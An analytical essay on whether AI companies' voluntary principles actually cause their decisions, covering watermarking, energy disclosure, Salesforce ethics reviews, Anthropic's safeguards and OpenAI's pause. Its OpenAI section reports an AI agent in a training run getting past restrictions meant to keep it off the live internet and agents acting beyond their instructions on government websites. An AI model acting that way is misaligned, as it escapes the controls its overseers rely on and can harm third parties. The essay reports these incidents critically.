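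*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models. In prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. In code, it lowered correctness by three points on one model and by too little to measure on the other, and the detector barely beat chance. These results concern the method in general, because outsiders could not test the versions in Claude and Gemini. No public tool could detect those versions, and neither company had released matched answers with and without the watermark.

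In August 2026 Anthropic promised to offer a detection service soon. This would help, though outsiders would depend on the company's own detector. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a test from the same month, found that seven providers appeared to have no public detector. Only one provider's detector recognised all the images made by that provider's own generator.

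### When a law arrives at the same time

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form. *Watermarking* (2026), an analysis of the rules, says that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

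Suppose 20 companies publish an honesty principle in January 2026. Fifteen of them sell image generators in the EU, and the other five sell them only outside the EU.

| | Marking images in January | Marking images in December |
|---|---|---|
| 15 companies that sell in the EU | 6 | 15 |
| 5 companies that don't | 2 | 2 |
| All 20 | 8 (40%) | 17 (85%) |

The new law is a better explanation than the principle for at least most of the 45-percentage-point rise. All nine companies that changed were subject to the new duty, and none of the companies outside the EU market changed, although they had published the same principle. A researcher who looked only at the totals would miss this difference and credit the principle with the rise. The principle could still have helped the EU sellers comply on time, but testing this would also require a group of EU sellers that had no principle.

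A comparison starting in July 2026, just before the duty began, would not work because companies had known about the duty for two years. Some would already have added marks to prepare for it, and the researcher would wrongly treat those marks as what companies do without a law.

Claude's watermark is a real example of this problem. Someone who knew only that Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 could attribute the change to any value the company had published. Anthropic says it did so "to comply with the EU AI Act". It had some reason to emphasise the law, since customers were objecting to the watermark and, according to press reports cited by Nemecek and colleagues, cancelling subscriptions, but the timing makes its explanation credible. Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region, so Claude's American users can't serve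 as a comparison group unaffected by the law.

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini products since 2024, two years before the legal duty began, so the law is a weaker explanation for its decision. OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it was withholding it. It was concerned, among other things, that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text and that detection would most affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing. A company could defend either decision with a principle about honesty or fairness.

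Comparing signers with non-signers won't separate the effects of the law from those of voluntary action either. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed its voluntary code on marking AI content by the end of July 2026. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, as it is with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Signers and non-signers have the same legal duty, so comparing them would show at most what the code adds to the law.

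### Energy and carbon figures

Developers rarely publish the energy figures that would show outsiders whether their models are "right-sized". *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño and Martínez-Fernández, 2023) examined 1,417 models and found that the share reporting carbon emissions had stopped growing. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, found that fewer than 0.2 per cent of Hugging Face's more than two million repositories use the site's emissions field. That figure somewhat overstates how secretive developers are, because many repositories contain copies or conversions of existing models that needed no new training.

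A smaller set of important models gives a fairer picture. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) classified 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 by whether their developers disclosed energy use or emissions directly, indirectly or not at all. Disclosure was indirect if outsiders could estimate these figures because the developer had reported the amount of computing or released the model for download. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had neither kind of disclosure.

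People also tend to use the models they know least about. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84 per cent of its usage went to models with no disclosure and 2 per cent to models with direct disclosure. Companies that take part in transparency scoring disclose little more. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy used in their final training run.

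Direct disclosure therefore fell during the years when Salesforce and others were publishing principles for generative AI. Luccioni and colleagues connect the fall with the spread of closed commercial models after ChatGPT. They did not compare companies that had a sustainability principle with companies that didn't, so the fall doesn't show that such principles failed. They also count a downloadable model as indirect disclosure, even if its developer released it for reasons unrelated to the environment.

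The figures that companies do publish can be difficult to interpret. To estimate the emissions from training a model, researchers multiply three quantities:

energy used by the processors × data-centre overhead × emissions per unit of electricity.

Wang and colleagues put a data centre's total energy use, including cooling and other overhead, at 1.2 to 1.7 times that of its processors. If the processors use 1,000 megawatt-hours, the data centre uses 1,200 to 1,700. At 50 kilograms of emissions per megawatt-hour, the total is 60 to 85 tonnes, and at 500 kilograms it is 600 to 850. A company could therefore cut its reported emissions by 90 per cent by training the same oversized model on cleaner electricity. That would help the climate but bring the model no closer to the right size, so for the part of Salesforce's guideline about model size, energy use is a better test than emissions.

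Salesforce helped to create such a test, the AI Energy Score, which it launched with Hugging Face in 2025 to give buyers a common way to compare how much energy models use when they answer requests. Luccioni and colleagues, one of whom works at Salesforce, collected measurements in which processors used 0.06 watt-hours per 1,000 queries to a tiny language model and 3,426 watt-hours per 1,000 queries to Command-R Plus, a large one. The two models do different jobs, so a fair rating has to compare models on the same task.

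Anyone with suitable hardware can measure the energy use of a downloadable model, but measuring a closed model requires its owner's help. Owners of inefficient models have little reason to help unless customers treat a missing score as a bad sign. This is the costly-signal theory again, and it works only if buyers look at the score. The existence of a score also doesn't show that Salesforce's own teams choose smaller models. To find out, someone would have to compare the energy use of the models in its products before and after the teams began to consult the score.

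When developers don't publish energy figures, people repeat outsiders' guesses. One popular claim is that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview in which Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who had no connection with OpenAI, said an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Somebody then multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the number or the comparison with a search.

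A single figure from the developer would be better, though it could also mislead. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests are short and use 0.42 watt-hours each, and the other 10 are long reasoning tasks that use 33 watt-hours each. The median request uses 0.42 watt-hours, but the average is about 3.7. A company could truthfully publish the median even though the average was nearly nine times as high. Readers would also need to know whether the figure included cooling, idle machines and a share of the energy spent on training.

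### Model cards and safety reports

For accuracy and safety, the file to check is usually the model card, where a developer should describe a model's limits and test results. Zhu notes, in reviewing earlier work, that Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and showed that developers fill them in unevenly. An empty section on limits may mean that the developer ran no tests, ran them and disliked the results, or saw no point in writing them up. A count of completed sections measures documentation, but it can't show whether a principle led anyone to complete them.

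A missing report is more telling if the company had promised one, as with xAI's Grok 4. But one release is too few to estimate how often developers break such promises. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list every major release by every company that made the promise and record when each report came out.

If a company releases a model on 1 March and its safety report on 22 March, customers spend three weeks without the results, and outsiders can't tell whether the tests were complete when managers approved the release. Anyone who checks a year later may find only the finished report, which can look just like one published on time. Zhu also found nine safety-policy files that companies had edited after publication while keeping the same web address or version label. A researcher who wants to measure lateness therefore has to save copies from the day of release.

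Repeated checks could also help establish causes. *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2024) proposes moving from one-off analyses of the site to cohort studies, which follow the same group over time. A study of model cards might follow 200 developers for two years and record when each adopts a documentation policy. It could then compare their cards from the six months before and after adoption with cards from developers who had no policy during the same months.

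This design would account for a change in the law that affected both groups equally, but not for other changes a developer makes around the time it adopts a policy. For example, a developer that hires a documentation specialist in May and publishes a policy in June would probably have better model cards by July even without the policy.

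## Case reports of single company decisions

Case reports can show how an individual developer reached a decision. A cohort study could not, though it could show whether developers document their models better, on average, after they adopt a policy. The best case reports include the options a company rejected and the problems it left unsolved. Their main weakness is that somebody chose the case, usually because it makes the company look good or bad.

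### Three tests of a cause

Many decisions agree with a company's principles without resulting from them. A case is good evidence that a principle caused a decision only if it passes three tests:

1. The company wrote the principle before it made the decision.
2. Following the principle was costly, in money, time or lost business.
3. Law, customers or publicity do not explain the decision just as well.

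The second test matters because companies do cheap things anyway. Suppose that 90 per cent of companies with a privacy principle encrypt their customers' data, and so do 85 per cent of otherwise identical companies without one. In the earlier notation, Y₁ is 0.90 and Y₀ is 0.85. If the principle never puts a company off encryption, the chance that it made the difference for a company that has the principle and encrypts is

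(Y₁ − Y₀) / Y₁ = 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 6 per cent.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of companies with the principle would give up a profitable product to protect privacy, but only 5 per cent of those without it would. The same formula gives 0.25 / 0.30, or 83 per cent.

Under the third test, publicity is a rival explanation only if the company would have faced the same pressure without a published text. A company may keep a promise because it fears headlines about breaking it, but there would be no such headlines without the promise, so this fear is one way a principle can work.

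A decision that fails a test may still have come from the principle, since staff can sincerely follow a rule that requires no sacrifice. But an outsider can't learn much from such a decision.

### How Salesforce reviews a product

In its February 2025 impact report, Salesforce describes how its ethics reviews work. A product team requests a review and fills in a questionnaire meant to identify possible risks. The ethics office scores the answers and reviews high-scoring products more closely. One of the office's product managers then studies what the product is for, how it works and who will use it, and lists the ways it could cause harm. The manager assesses each risk with and without the planned safeguards. If a safeguard needs more testing, a separate team checks that it works.

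Reviewers file ethical problems as "bugs" in the system that engineers already use to track software faults. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline based on that score. An unresolved bug "has the potential to block or delay a launch". Unlike the five guidelines on a web page, which an engineer can forget, an open bug stays on the team's list until somebody closes it.

Salesforce's filing with the OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), describes the process in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

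The company has since added automated sorting of the questionnaires. In the year to January 2026, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 features for customers, or about twelve a week. At that rate, many reviews probably went little further than the questionnaire. Salesforce does not say alongside these totals how many launches its reviewers blocked or delayed. If they blocked none, teams may have fixed every serious problem in time, or reviewers may have been reluctant to use their power. The bug records could help settle this by showing how many severe ethical bugs were still open on launch day.

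### The cases Salesforce chose

Salesforce's review of its sales agent, which emails potential customers, is the most informative of the company's own cases. The reviewers saw a risk that the agent would send messages no manager had read, so by default the system batches and delays the emails so that a manager can read them first. The agent also passes questions outside its set topics to a person and stops writing to anyone who replies with abuse.

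Salesforce admits that this oversight has a gap. The system stores each email in the recipient's record, so a manager whose agent has written to 2,000 people cannot easily see everything it is sending. The company said that the version it reviewed "faces challenges in providing dynamic and scalable oversight" and that it was still developing dashboards. The reviewers apparently did not make the dashboards a condition of release. Companies seldom volunteer this sort of detail, which makes the rest of the account more believable.

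The delay passes the first test, because Salesforce published its empowerment guideline before it built the agent, but it does less well on the others. Delaying an email is a minor inconvenience, especially if customers can change the default. A business that buys a sales agent also has its own reasons to want a manager to check the emails, since a bad email could lose the business a customer.

A second case in the 2025 report is about a tool that summarises students' records for their advisers. The reviewers worried that it would repeat stereotypes from advisers' notes. They approved it with instructions telling the model to rely on facts and avoid assumptions based on demographics. The product team had already tested for bias, and the reviewers "suggested" further testing without making approval depend on the result.

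Salesforce's *Responsible AI in practice* presents six newer cases. The last column of this table gives a rival explanation for each, some of which come from Salesforce's own account.

| Case | What Salesforce changed | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that estimates which courses a new college will recognise | Replaced approximate matching of course names with structured data, and labelled results as estimates | Wrong matches make a poor product |
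| Agent that takes complaints for public bodies | Restricted sensitive types of complaint and removed ready-made settings | Public bodies would blame Salesforce for a mishandled report of abuse |
| Policy on personal advice | Barred customers from giving people AI-generated medical, legal or financial advice without a professional | Existing law on licensed professions |
| Chat and voice agents | Tested them with disabled users and made replies clearer | Clearer replies help every user |
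| Accessibility checker | Put automatic checks into developers' tools | Late fixes take more work |
| Slack, its messaging service | Began scanning for child sexual abuse material | Legal duties and the risk of scandal |

The complaint agent comes closest to passing the second test. Ready-made settings help sell software because customers can start using it immediately. Salesforce removed them so that each public body would have to decide how its agent should handle complaints. That makes the product less convenient, although a careful buyer might prefer it.

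In the Slack case, Salesforce writes that policy commitments are "aspirational rather than operational" without people and tools to enforce them. This describes decoupling well, and it also applies to Salesforce's own five guidelines.

None of the six cases ended with Salesforce cancelling a product. The company could have found six successes even if its reviews seldom mattered. If only 2 per cent of about 610 reviews had changed anything, it would have had twelve cases to choose from. By contrast, the decision to switch off data masking for agents, which put another aim ahead of privacy, appears only in a footnote to the 2025 report.

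Salesforce published a second annual report in 2026 and says in its summary that the new case studies "demonstrate how these reviews directly shape product decisions". The published cases show that products changed, but not what the teams would have done without a review. For example, a team whose agent kept failing to match courses would presumably have fixed it once customers complained.

### Facial recognition, and a case Salesforce did not choose

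Salesforce also presents its refusal to develop facial recognition as a case study in its ethical use policy. The decision fails the first test because the company made it in 2017 and wrote its first AI principles in 2018, so the principles can't have caused it. The same concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy may have led to both. The refusal probably also cost Salesforce little, since a company that sells software for managing customers needs facial recognition less than one that sells security cameras.

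The ethics office seems to have changed little in 2026. Paula Goldman, who co-wrote the 2023 guidelines, still ran it that September, according to the website for Goldman's *Manage the Machine* (2026). Salesforce cut just under 1,000 jobs early in the year. *Salesforce Lays Off Nearly 1,000 Employees in Early 2026 Cuts* (Semjonova, 2026) lists product management and the Agentforce team among the affected areas, but not the ethics office. The office's reviewers are product managers, so the list doesn't rule out cuts among them.

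Salesforce employees raised a case that the company would not have chosen itself. TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* describes an internal letter about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), signed by 1,400 people. The signers feared that ICE would use Agentforce to process tip-line reports and argued that this could violate Salesforce's policies on the ethical and humane use of technology.

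The letter is the best evidence from Salesforce for the focal-point theory. The signers didn't have to persuade one another that ethics mattered, because they could quote their employer. But the letter shows only that staff used the text, not that the text affected the sale, which is the decision at issue. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, is a long-standing Salesforce customer, and employees have protested about it since 2018, the year of the first AI principles.

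### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's decision of May 2025 was much more closely connected to a written rule. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and requires stronger protections as models become more capable. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to treat a new model as having crossed this threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it.

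On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The policy required the protections unless the company could rule out the danger, so the step was mandatory, although the company's announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), called it precautionary.

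The protections included filters that monitor conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. In research that Anthropic had published earlier that year, similar filters raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Both increases hurt a company that sells access to its models, though far less than withholding a model would.

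The other explanations are fairly weak. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models did not begin until August 2025, and California's law came later. Few customers would have asked for a filter that sometimes blocks their own questions. Anthropic benefits from looking careful, but on the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the stronger protections. A company that only wanted to look careful could have advertised those protections for both models. One would expect the two models to be treated differently if staff were applying the threshold.

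There are two reasons not to give the rule full credit. First, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for this level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and skill who tries to steal the weights. The company therefore met its rule partly by making it easier to meet. It did so openly, and Zhu records that Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision from that one onwards. Second, people who write a detailed rule about biological weapons were already worried about them, and might have built similar filters without the rule, perhaps on a different date.

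Even so, this case is the strongest evidence here that a voluntary text changed a released product. The case involved a specific rule with a threshold and a required action, unlike anything in Salesforce's five guidelines.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused its most advanced work for several days in September 2026. This was probably more costly, but it is less clear that a prior rule required it. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI therefore stopped that run. It "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable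 models until it had confirmed the repair and done more testing.

The first stop and the wider pause were separate decisions. A safety case depends on its assumptions, and when one proves false, the company no longer has a reason to think the run is safe. The first stop therefore followed from an argument OpenAI had made in advance. The wider pause may have too, if the other runs depended on the same network restrictions, but OpenAI described it as something it decided afterwards, which suggests judgement more than a rule.

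An older OpenAI rule, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, required the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. By then, the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. The older rule may help explain the August pause, but OpenAI attributed the September pause to the failed network restriction, a different trigger. On the public evidence, the September pause was consistent with OpenAI's written commitments, but no earlier published rule clearly required all of it.

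The length of the pause is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, counting from the incident. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt to Friday 25 September. If the wider pause began then, it lasted about six days. Either way, OpenAI delayed its most valuable work, so the decision passes the second test.

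It does worst on the third. According to Condon, the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. In a statement of its policy goals, OpenAI supported international rules on when development should "slow or stop". A pause that week answered the critics and supported the company's own campaign. Publicity explains the first stop much less well, because the internet breach gave engineers sufficient reason to stop.

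New federal rules were an unlikely motive, since President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". State law is harder to rule out, because California can now fine large developers that violate their own frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices meet California and EU law. OpenAI says there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

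Separating the two documents could make future cases easier to judge, because the law is less likely to explain why a company follows a burdensome rule that appears only in its voluntary document. The separation may also protect the company if courts decide that only the legal document is enforceable. Anthropic has a similar legal document, and Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the document's three earlier versions from the website that hosts it. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

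OpenAI said that it expects to "hit pause" again. A future breach that attracts no press attention would better test whether an internal rule or publicity leads it to pause. If OpenAI stopped all comparable runs then too, an internal rule would become the more likely explanation.

### Google's weapons pledge

A staff protest led Google to give up a military contract and to pledge not to build AI for weapons. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google told staff at the start of June that it would not renew the contract. About a week after that decision, it published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

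A better test came that October, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. This time the principles were already in place, and withdrawing could cost Google a lot of revenue. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, but it also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications would have been a serious obstacle even without the principles.

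Google's later conduct makes the certifications look more important. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, it accepted a place on JEDI's successor contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. The comparison isn't exact, because JEDI would have gone to a single company, while four companies shared the later contract. Under the later contract, Google could choose which tasks to compete for and avoid any that would break the pledge.

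On 4 February 2025 Google removed the entire list of AI applications it had said it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the new principles, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

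Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the removal meant Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

International law permits many weapons, so Google could now build a lawful targeting system that the 2018 list would have ruled out. The new promise is therefore not equivalent to the old one, though many people would find the executives' argument for wanting military customers persuasive. As with Meta's replacement of "Do not release", the removal suggests that somebody at the company thought the old text still mattered. We don't know how many contracts the pledge stopped before its removal. Companies seldom leave a public record of work they turn down, so the pledge may have had more effect than the known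 cases suggest.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The policy that led Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4 also contained a more demanding promise, which was to pause training if the company could not put the required safeguards in place for a model. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer commits it to pause on its own. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

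Anthropic argued mainly that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had moved towards promoting AI instead of regulating it, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised more public reporting on risk, and according to Time it would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

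This argument resembles the earlier example of two companies that share a reputation, in which a company loses money by testing alone. Its weakness is that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Part of the promise's value was that it did not depend on rivals, and a promise to pause only if everyone else did would have been much less impressive. Anthropic's case is stronger when it relies on what the company could not have known in 2023, such as how hard it would be to prove that a model was safe.

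Whether a pause by one leading company would reduce the danger depends on whether competitors would also slow down, use the time to overtake it, or face new rules because of the pause. Anthropic never tested this, because it removed its promise to pause without ever announcing a pause under it.

The same policy therefore produced one result when compliance meant adding filters and another when it might have meant stopping. Anthropic may have foreseen a pause and changed the rule to avoid it, or it may simply have concluded that the rule was bad and preferred to change it before anyone relied on it. Internal forecasts from early 2026 of when its models would outrun its safeguards would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's pause seven months later shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, but stopping for six to eleven days is a much smaller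 sacrifice than stopping until a hard safety problem is solved.
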